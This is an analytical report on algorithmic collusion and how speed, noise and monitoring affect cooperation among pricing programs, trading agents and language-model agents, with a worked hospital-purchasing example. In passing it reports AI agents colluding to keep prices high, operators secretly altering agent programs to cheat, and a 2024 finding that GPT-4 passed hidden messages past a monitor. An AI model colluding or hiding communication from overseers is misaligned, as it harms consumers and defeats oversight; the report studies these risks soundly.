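The shape of the shocks also makes cheating easier to detect than it first appears. If two firms are supposed to produce 75 each, the price must be 140 or 160. A firm that overproduces by 10 pushes it to 130 or 150, which honest play never produces. Only overproduction of exactly 20 can pass for weak demand, and even that is detectable half the time. Rational players who remembered the past and knew each other's plans could punish only when the price was impossible under honest play, so they would never punish by mistake. The same is true with five demand levels. The programs therefore started unprovoked price wars because their strategies were crude, and better use of the same evidence would have avoided them. With normally distributed noise, no price would prove that a firm had cheated.

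The five-level version has 12.5 times the variance of the two-level one. Firms would face that much noise if they moved 12.5 times as often and evidence arrived at a fixed rate. But moving that often would also raise their discount factor to 0.996, whereas the programs kept 0.95. The comparison therefore tests how speed affects the evidence but not how it affects the temptation to cheat.

Speed also affects learning, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one move an hour, 500,000 periods take 57 years; at one move a second, they take less than six days. Programs can also train in simulation before deployment, although part of what they learn is specific to one partner. When Calzolari and colleagues matched trained programs with new opponents, the collusive gain fell from about 75 to about 40 per cent, then recovered to more than 60 per cent within a few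 thousand periods. Fast play could therefore help programs discover this kind of collusion, even though in theory it makes such collusion harder to sustain.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, describes the usual view that prices exceed the competitive level either because of threats or because someone fails to maximize profit. *Algorithmic Collusion*, by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), studies a failure of the second kind, in which noise is central.

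The two sellers use the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. Each seller's program records its average profit so far at each of 91 possible prices and adds a bonus that is larger the less often it has tried that price. It then charges the price with the highest total. The program doesn't use its competitor's prices and treats their effect on its profit as random noise, so it has no way of punishing a rival.

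In Hansen and colleagues' main simulations, the competitive price is 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price is 0.80. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio in the profit figures, ran 500 simulations for each ratio, and looked at the last 1,000 of the two million periods in each run.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs in which the two prices ended less than a cent apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
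| 0.2 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

Their proof for two prices and no noise shows how this happens. Each program tries both prices once in the first two periods. The two programs then have identical records, so they make the same choice in every later period. From then on, each program observes the profit from a price only when its rival charges the same price. The high price therefore looks better, and the share of periods with the low price falls towards zero. Each program would earn more by undercutting alone, but it almost never observes the profit from doing so.

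With enough noise, the records differ and the programs experiment at different times. They then learn that undercutting is profitable, and the price falls. If the programs experiment at random instead of by UCB, the median price stays at 0.41 or 0.42 at every level of noise.

Better information goes with higher prices, as in the theory, but there are no punishments. So an outsider who saw prices rise as data improved could not infer that the sellers were threatening one another.

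The effect of speed depends on how a period is defined. Hansen and colleagues mention two common choices, a fixed interval such as 15 minutes and a fixed number of customers such as 100. If the number of customers is fixed, faster trade doesn't change the quality of each reading. If the period is a time interval, shortening it reduces the number of customers in it, and if their randomness averages out in the usual way, the signal-to-noise ratio falls in proportion to the square root of the interval's length. Making the interval 100 times shorter would then lower the ratio from 10 to 1, which in these simulations corresponds to a fall in the median price from 0.75 to 0.64. But this calculation can't replace a simulation, because it doesn't account for the far greater number of periods that faster programs would complete in the same real time.

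Hansen and colleagues also re-examined prices of 830 best-selling products on Amazon, which other researchers had recorded every 25 minutes. For products with steady demand, the top two sellers' prices moved together more closely and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits their account, but they had to estimate how steady demand was from the number of new reviews, and they could not observe the sellers' algorithms or costs. They do not claim to have shown the cause.

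### Retailers that reprice hourly, daily or weekly

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) compare real sellers that change prices at different speeds. They recorded hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers for about a year and a half, starting in April 2018. Two of the retailers could change a price within an hour. A third changed prices once a day, in the early morning, and the other two changed them once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

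For identical products, the second-fastest retailer charged 6.6 per cent more than the fastest. The retailer that updated its prices daily charged 9.6 per cent more than the fastest, and the two that updated weekly charged 28 and 33 per cent more. The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In the 72 hours after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for that product 13 per cent more often than it otherwise would have, and the second-fastest did so 34 per cent more often.

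Brown and MacKay explain the price gaps with a model that excludes punishment. A slow seller knows that a fast one will undercut whatever price it posts, so it gains little by posting a low one. Under the demand function from Hansen and colleagues' simulations, a seller that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6p′. If both sellers set prices at the same time, each charges 0.40 and earns 0.144. If the slow seller must commit to a price before the fast one picks its best reply, the slow seller charges 0.46 and earns 0.146, while the fast one charges 0.42 and earns 0.158. Both gain without any threat of punishment, and the fast seller gains more.

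Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to their data and estimate that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent. They also point out that algorithms could make true collusion less likely, because when firms earn more without an agreement, the threat of a return to ordinary competition does less to deter them from breaking one.

This is the only study of software considered here that compares different speeds of play. However, it compares fast and slow sellers in one market, while the theory compares markets in which everybody is fast with markets in which everybody is slow. The retailers' prices were also public, so the signals were not noisy. Finally, the five retailers may differ in ways other than speed that affect what they charge.

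### Petrol stations that see every price

The German petrol market is closer to a case of a whole market speeding up. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations there after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, they measured the number of price changes a day, the speed of reaction to competitors, and the responses to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks, as happened at about 20 per cent of stations.

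Adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. This estimate relies on adoption across each station's brand, because stations that chose the software themselves might have differed in other ways. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. In those markets, adopters became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a competitor did, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

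The law requires German stations to report every price change within a minute, and websites and apps publish the new prices. Competitors can therefore monitor each other almost perfectly, and in theory fast reactions should help collusion under that condition. The results are consistent with this prediction, but they cannot be used to test what the theory predicts about noise.

These findings also do not isolate the effect of speed. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that margins began to rise only about a year after all stations in a market had adopted pricing software. They dated adoption partly by faster reactions, so the stations were probably reacting faster well before margins rose. The delay is consistent with programs slowly learning not to undercut, and suggests that speed alone was not enough to raise margins. Stations in the same market may also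 have used the same software, but the researchers could not observe whether they did.

### Trading programs in quiet and noisy markets

Financial markets are fast, and monitoring is poor because traders can hide behind the orders of others. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulate a market in which several informed speculators trade through reinforcement-learning programs. Other investors' orders, made for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, add noise to the price. The programs learn to trade less aggressively against each other and sustain profits above the competitive level without agreement or communication. This happens in both quiet and noisy markets, but the mechanism differs.

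If there is little noise and many investors ignore information, the programs learn price-trigger strategies of the kind Green and Porter described. Under other conditions, the profits come from what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* calls the first route collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the second collusion through "artificial stupidity". The second appears when the programs' ability to learn is low relative to the complexity of the market.

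A learning program over-prunes when it drops an action after a few unlucky results and so never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. If it overrates an action instead, it keeps using that action and soon corrects its estimate. If large, aggressive trades have the most variable results, programs will wrongly drop them more often than cautious ones, which weakens competition even without any threats.

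Averaging over many results would solve the problem, but many learning programs average over only a few. With the learning rate of 0.15 that Calzolari and colleagues used, a program's estimate of an action's immediate profit is never more precise than the mean of about 12 results, however long it trains. That is 12 minutes of evidence for a program that trades once a minute, and 12 seconds for one that trades once a second. If evidence arrives at a fixed rate, faster trading would therefore make over-pruning worse. Speed could then weaken collusion by threats while strengthening accidental collusion, and it would be impossible to tell from total profits which had changed.

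*Too Noisy to Collude?*, a preliminary draft by Zhang (2025), argues that regulators could prevent algorithmic collusion by lowering the quality of the data that pricing programs use. The evidence for this is mixed. Noise brought prices close to the competitive level among Hansen and colleagues' sellers, but it reduced collusion only moderately among Q-learning programs that punish each other. In the trading simulations, profits stayed high despite the noise because the programs had another way of reaching them.

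### Language models in repeated games

Researchers have also tested large language models, which start with a lot of knowledge about cooperation and don't have to learn punishment by trial and error. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 often use the prisoner's dilemma.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) has the set-up closest to imperfect monitoring. The experimenters prompt a model to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, ask it to write a strategy in ordinary language, and have that strategy converted into a computer program. Each program plays 1,000 rounds against every other program. In some matches, each move has a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite, so an apparent defection may be an accident.

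The level of cooperation depends heavily on how a strategy responds to such accidents. Two programs that play tit for tat each copy the other's last move, so they repeat every accident back and forth. With a 10 per cent error rate, they end up cooperating in only half of their moves. If each forgives a third of the defections it sees, the share rises to 79 per cent, compared with a maximum of 90 per cent for any pair. A model that writes "always retaliate" into its strategy therefore loses much of the value of cooperation by punishing accidental defections, while a model that forgives everything would lose it to players that exploit its forgiveness.

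But this noise occurs with each move, however much time passes between moves. More rounds therefore bring more evidence, as they do for the buyer who tests every delivery, and the players also know whose move it was. Faster play should then help. Even if models coped well with random errors, that would not show that they could cope with fast play when evidence arrives at a fixed rate.

Other experiments have the model choose each move itself. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models receive the history of play as messages and compete against classical strategies. Because the wording of the instructions can strongly influence the choices, the researchers first tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the most consistent results. The models won more, and by more points, as the number of rounds increased. A longer match gives players more time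 to learn about an opponent, but it doesn't make them react sooner.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) covers tournaments in which the game may end after any round and the models explain their moves in writing. A lower chance of ending corresponds to greater patience, not to faster play. The explanations could help show whether a model cooperates because it expects retaliation or for another reason, such as habit or a friendly-sounding prompt, though the stated reason may not be the real one.

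In *From Apology to Action* (2026), copies of the same model play each other and can apologise. The experiment tests Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 under three sets of payoffs, and examines whether cooperation follows an apology and how the opponent responds. Apologies matter more when moves can go wrong, because they can help a player tell an accident from a betrayal. But apologising doesn't lower a player's payoff, so a cheat can do it as easily as an honest player. Human subjects who could chat asked for leniency most often when they had the least evidence per move. A similar comparison with language models would be easy to run.

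### What a test of speed would require

The expected effect of speed differs for each way of keeping prices high. The table applies when evidence arrives at a fixed rate and all players speed up together.

| What keeps prices or profits high | Found by | Likely effect of shorter periods |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment after a low price | Calzolari and colleagues; Dou and colleagues in quiet markets | Falls, because false alarms multiply |
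| Programs that experiment in step | Hansen and colleagues | Uncertain: each reading is noisier, but there are more of them |
| Dropping good actions after bad luck | Dou and colleagues in other markets | Rises, if the programs average over a fixed number of results |
| Undercutting a slower seller | Brown and MacKay | Little, if the sellers' relative speeds stay the same |

In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's example, firms that move 100 times a year can keep at most about 12 per cent of the collusive gain. Calzolari and colleagues' market would suit a direct test of this limit. To reproduce 100 moves a year, an experimenter would replace the two demand levels with a normally distributed shock with a standard deviation of 90 and raise the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.999. For comparison, the programs should also play with the same discount factor and full knowledge of each other's outputs, since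 a higher discount factor could itself change how well they learn.

Suppose the programs that observed only the price still kept 70 per cent of the gain. They could not all be playing the kind of equilibrium the theory describes, and the experimenter could test what was holding output down. One way is to force a program to cheat, as Calzolari and colleagues did, and see whether its rival retaliates. Another is to freeze one program's strategy and retrain the other against it. If the retrained program earned more by overproducing, its earlier restraint would have been a failure to learn rather than a response to a threat.

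## What follows for AI agents that act at machine speed

None of the studies of software varied the speed of play and the noise together, so anyone who wants to know what speed will do to AI agents has to reason from the theory. The argument that fast agents will cooperate less runs as follows:

1. AI agents will move far more often per unit of real time than people do.
2. Evidence about each other's conduct will not grow in proportion.
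3. The evidence arrives gradually, or as good news.
4. It does not show which agent was responsible.
5. The agents cannot commit themselves to ignoring fresh news.
6. Cooperation that depends on mutual punishment therefore weakens as the agents speed up.

This is an inference from the models. Researchers and officials who wrote about fast AI agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly discussed other dangers. Each premise holds for only some agents, and cooperation can survive if even one premise is false.

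Suppose two hospitals buy supplies through a joint account and split the bill. Each has an AI agent that places orders. An agent can compare offers carefully, which uses its own hospital's computing time, or it can take the first acceptable offer. Each hospital gains π = 1 a year if both agents buy carefully rather than carelessly. A hospital whose agent alone is careless gains another g = 0.5, and both hospitals discount at r = 0.1 a year. If they suspect carelessness, both give up careful buying, so the punishment hurts them equally.

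### How often agents can change course

Trading programs already act far more often than people do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that competition forces traders to use programs that act much faster than the people who oversee them. Its example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

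In the models, the period length is how long an action stays in force. An agent that compares a thousand offers in a second and then signs a one-year supply contract therefore has a period length of one year.

People can also slow agents down. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Most of these agents supported decisions that people still made and carried out, so the firms moved at a human pace. That may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario from the AI developer Anthropic in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. The people in such a company could not approve every move.

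Most official warnings about speed concern agents that all do the same thing at once. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports the deputy governor's concern that trading agents could amplify volatility by reacting in unison. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports a warning from Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that agents acting for bank customers could accelerate a bank run. A bank run can happen without cooperation breaking down between two partners who judge each other's conduct, so these warnings are not evidence for or against the argument.

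### Whether the evidence keeps up

The hospitals' joint bill also depends on market prices and on how many patients need treatment. Faster ordering doesn't make it easier to tell from the bill whether an agent was careless. If one careless agent would raise a year's bill by three standard deviations, an hour of carelessness would raise that hour's bill by only 0.03 standard deviations, and a second of carelessness would raise that second's bill by 0.0005.

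Some evidence depends on slow events in the outside world. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's examples of what even self-improving AI could not speed up include learning what a drug does over decades of use. If two agents choose drugs together and can judge each other only by the patients' long-term health, their evidence will arrive at the same rate however quickly they choose.

The same purchasing agents could instead keep signed logs. A digital signature is a cryptographic code that shows who made an entry and that nobody has altered it since. If each hospital can tell from the other's log whether an order was careful, every order brings new evidence. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) translates the kinds of monitoring in game theory into what learning agents observe. Software designers can partly choose what their agents observe. With complete and readable logs, the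 hospitals could sustain cooperation at any period length up to about eleven years, and greater speed could only help them.

Someone or something still has to judge the log entries. Suppose the hospitals use a language model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it misreads a clause in the purchasing rules and classifies every careful order as careless. An honest agent then has a 5 per cent chance of producing exactly the record that a careless one would. Because every call repeats the same misreading, no number of calls can make that record more than 20 times as likely from a careless agent as from an honest one.

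A second reader that makes such an error independently and just as often would raise the limit to 400. But two language models may share their errors. Hammond and colleagues warn that a few models could end up making the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

### Gradual news, discounts and near-misses

The joint bill is gradual news because it gives the hospitals information a little at a time. If the hospitals instead judged their agents by the rare bulk discounts they found, each discount would be good news, since careless agents find fewer. If two hospitals always act alike and rely on either signal alone, they lose all cooperation when their agents can change course fast enough.

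Purchasing mistakes are bad news, and bad-news signals can support some cooperation at any speed if they are frequent enough. Suppose the wrong drug reaches a ward once in 100 years when both agents are careful and five times as often when one is careless. Carelessness then adds 0.04 mistakes a year. Even if every mistake ended a relationship worth 8.75 to each hospital, the expected loss would be 0.35 a year, less than the 0.5 gained from carelessness.

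Near-misses, in which a pharmacist catches the wrong order in time, may be 100 times as frequent. There would then be one a year if all the agents buy carefully and five a year if one is careless. The hospitals could deter carelessness by ending cooperation after only one near-miss in 70, and each would keep 87.5% of the full value.

The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. One of its executives described such reporting for AI agents as a priority for regulation and national security. We can infer from the theory that it could also help partners deter each other, provided each report arrives as a separate event. A safety score that averaged thousands of small errors would make the news gradual again.

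### Who was responsible

The joint bill does not show which agent was careless, and in open networks it may be unclear whom an agent is acting for. CNA reports that Barr warned that banks may be unable to confirm whether a customer has authorized an agent that tries to use their account.

Several bodies want to change this. The FCA is working on a framework for the identity, delegated authority and accountability of agents in finance. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, calls for standardized agent IDs and model registries. If the hospitals had separate records of what each agent bought, the hospital whose agent had a bad record could pay a larger share of future bills while both kept buying carefully, so false alarms would move money between the hospitals without wasting any.

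An ID shows who placed an order, but if the hospitals can judge the buying only by their joint bill, they still cannot tell whose carelessness raised it.

An agent's ID must also last longer than the punishment. Hammond and colleagues expect unique identifiers to make reputation systems possible, but they also point out that operators can easily create and destroy agents. An operator who can replace an agent that has a bad record has little to fear from punishment unless the record is tied to the operator.

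### Programs that stay fixed

A firm that sees the price every day cannot credibly promise to ignore it until the end of the month. A software operator may be able to keep such a promise, because the program or model that chooses an agent's moves can change much less often than the moves themselves. The policy update interval is the time between changes to that program or model. If a hospital installs a program that is either always careful or always careless and leaves it alone for a month, it has in effect made a single move that lasts a month. The other hospital can then judge that move by a month's bill.

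The next table applies the formula for symmetric play to the joint bill. In every row, the agents could be placing orders each second.

| Policy update interval | Effect of a careless program on the bill, in standard deviations | Best payoff for each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 day | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 1 week | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 1 month | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 3 months | 1.5 | 0.996 |

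This works only if the program does not react strategically to news within the interval. Suppose the hospitals judge their agents by the bulk discounts they find. Two careful agents together find three a quarter on average, but only one if either is careless. The hospitals stop cooperating, with some probability, after a quarter without a discount. A program that is always careless raises the chance of such a quarter from 5 to 37 per cent. A program that is careful until the first discount and careless afterwards leaves the chance at 5 per cent, even though it is careless for 68 per cent of the quarter on average. It can exploit news in this way even if nobody changes the program during the quarter.

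Language-model agents could easily behave like this. A model's weights may stay fixed for months, but if its input includes recent results, its behavior can change in response to them. An agent that learns after every move has a policy update interval as short as the time between its moves. The operator can also rewrite the model's instructions without changing its weights. Freezing the weights therefore guarantees a long policy update interval only if the operator also freezes the instructions and keeps the relevant results out of the input.

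The tests that Capitaine and colleagues propose deter players from cheating at a constant rate, so they suit programs that cannot react. The researchers' proofs use a relaxed notion of equilibrium, which lets players disregard extreme histories whose probability approaches zero. A program that never checks its own record cannot exploit such histories.

The other side must also be able to check that the program has not changed. The firms in Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model would secretly choose the shortest possible period if they could, and an operator who could secretly update a program would have the same incentive. In principle, one agent could read another's code or test it on sample inputs before dealing with it. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that mutual access to code had not yet found practical applications.

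They also suggest that regulators of the most important systems might need to limit the size and frequency of learning updates to prevent unstable feedback between agents. Such limits would also give partners more data on each version of a program, though this is this report's inference from the theory and not part of their proposal.

### Whose discount rate counts

Every calculation so far has used the hospitals' discount rate, but the agents may weigh the future differently. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives each agent a private discount factor. It assumes the agents see every action, so it does not show what happens when the evidence is noisy.

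Whose discount rate matters depends on who can cheat. An operator who chooses the program and keeps the profits will weigh the gain from a careless program against their own future losses. Between updates, the agent chooses the moves, and its objective determines whether those losses count. If both can cheat independently, the threat of punishment has to deter both, and the one with the higher discount rate is harder to deter. An agent whose objective covers only its current task has no reason to avoid a punishment that begins after the task ends, however patient its operator is.

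Designers of learning programs often set the discount factor, δ, per move, as Calzolari and colleagues did when they fixed it at 0.95. With that value and one move a month, a payoff due in a year counts for 54 per cent of the same payoff today. At one move a second, a payoff due in a minute counts for less than 5 per cent. Because δ is fixed per move, speeding up such a program raises its discount rate per second by the same factor, and the gain from cheating does not shrink relative to future payoffs.

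If evidence arrives at a fixed rate, an agent with a fixed discount factor δ per move gets less evidence per move as it speeds up, but does not discount the next move any less. Suppose each hospital's agent has its own noisy record, and carelessness changes the record by three standard deviations in a year. With the hospitals' discount rate of 0.1, the ratio of detectability to 1−δ is about 90 in fast play. With δ fixed at 0.95, the ratio is 22 for monthly moves, 0.5 for daily moves and 0.02 for hourly moves. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound, hourly agents could sustain very little cooperation, even though their records show who was careless.

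Short-lived identities have a similar effect. If an operator discards its agent's ID once a month on average, and the punishment disappears with it, the effective discount rate rises from 0.1 to 12.1 a year. With the noisy individual records, the ratio falls from 90 to about 0.7. With complete logs and hourly moves, the partners could still cooperate, because the other hospital would respond to a careless order long before the ID was likely to disappear.

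### How far the conclusion reaches

The argument is strongest for two agents that learn continuously, see only their joint result and cannot make a punishment fall on just one of them. Even then, the five premises do not rule out all cooperation. Two purchasing agents could take turns being careful, like Sannikov and Skrzypacz's partners with joint revenue, but they would lose any savings that require both to be careful at once.

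Cooperation can also rest on something other than punishment. The hospitals could sign an enforceable contract or merge. Hammond and colleagues discuss how an agent that expects a near-copy of itself, built on the same model, to make the same choice may conclude that it should cooperate, even if the two meet only once. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, but it doesn't depend on how fast the agents interact or how noisy their signals are.

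The theory also assumes that agents respond to future losses, and current language models may not do so reliably. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) compared one-off and repeated games between language-model agents and found that, in most cases, the agents cooperated less in the repeated games. The exception was pairs in which both agents had a cooperative personality, who always cooperated. The comparison used only the final round of each repeated game, so it may understate cooperation in earlier rounds if the agents knew when the game would end.

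Developers could influence how agents punish. Hammond and colleagues suggest that a readiness to punish is often essential to cooperation, but that carefully calibrated punishments would work better than vengefulness, which is crude. The false-alarm calculations also support calibrated punishment. In the near-miss example, an agent that ended cooperation after every near-miss instead of one in 70 would reduce the value of the relationship from 0.875 to about 0.09.

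### The same measures for partners and for cartels

A designer who wants the hospitals' agents to cooperate can add event alarms, keep individual records, deliver reports in batches or lengthen commitments. Each of these would also help two competing sellers collude when their software sees only a noisy price. The table compares the two cases when moves are very fast. The sellers' figures come from Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example, in which the gain from full collusion is the difference between 0.125 and 0.111. Both columns use r = 0.1 a year.

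| What the designer changes | Hospitals' payoff (full cooperation = 1) | Share of the collusive gain that sellers can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: only a joint bill or a market price | 0 | 0 |
| Alarms that cheating makes five times as frequent | 0.88 | 72% |
| A separate record for each agent | Close to 1 for patient players | Close to 100% for patient players |
| Reports in batches (a quarterly bill, a yearly average price) | 0.89 | About 80% |
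| Programs that stay fixed for a month and do not react | 0.97 | Roughly 40 to 60% |

For the sellers, an alarm might be a customer's public complaint that a rival received a secret discount. A seller that cheats on full collusion gains 1.125 times what collusion is worth to it. If alarms occur once a year under honest play and five times a year under cheating, and small breaches set them off as often as large ones, deterrence costs 1.125/4, or 28 per cent, of the collusive gain.

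Sellers can seldom delay news about prices, so fixed pricing programs are a more realistic concern than batched news. A rule limiting how often sellers can update their pricing software might calm a volatile market, but it could also make the sellers' threats more credible.

The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends some of these measures, including agent IDs and incident reporting, and also wants evaluations that test for collusion. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The theory suggests that the same records could help either honest partners or a cartel, depending on the market.

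It matters who receives the evidence. The hospitals need to see each other's logs, but a competition authority could collect sellers' logs without passing them to rivals. This would help it investigate collusion without helping the sellers monitor each other. The sellers' data may be difficult to keep apart if their agents can exchange it secretly. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, passed hidden messages to another model without detection in 26 per cent of attempts, while weaker models succeeded less often.

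Whether faster oversight helps depends on its purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants automated containment that can respond at the speed of AI systems, which makes sense when damage spreads quickly. When the purpose is deterrence, checking the same noisy signal, such as a bill, every second adds no evidence and can multiply false alarms.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is considering switches that would halt trading in an emergency. If a halt stops both the trades and the evidence they produce, it leaves the amount of evidence per move unchanged. To make noisy evidence more useful, a rule would have to hold actions fixed while evidence kept accumulating.

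Longer commitments are also risky, because nobody can easily correct a program that punishes by mistake. Hammond and colleagues call the power to make commitments "dual-use", since it can support threats and extortion as well as cooperation. They recount how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in 2003 and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but trusted it.

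The hospitals could reduce this danger by keeping the right to stop their programs at any time, as long as the other side can see when a program is stopped and stopping it switches the hospital to a default that brings it no gain. A hospital could then end a mistaken punishment without gaining a hidden way to cheat.
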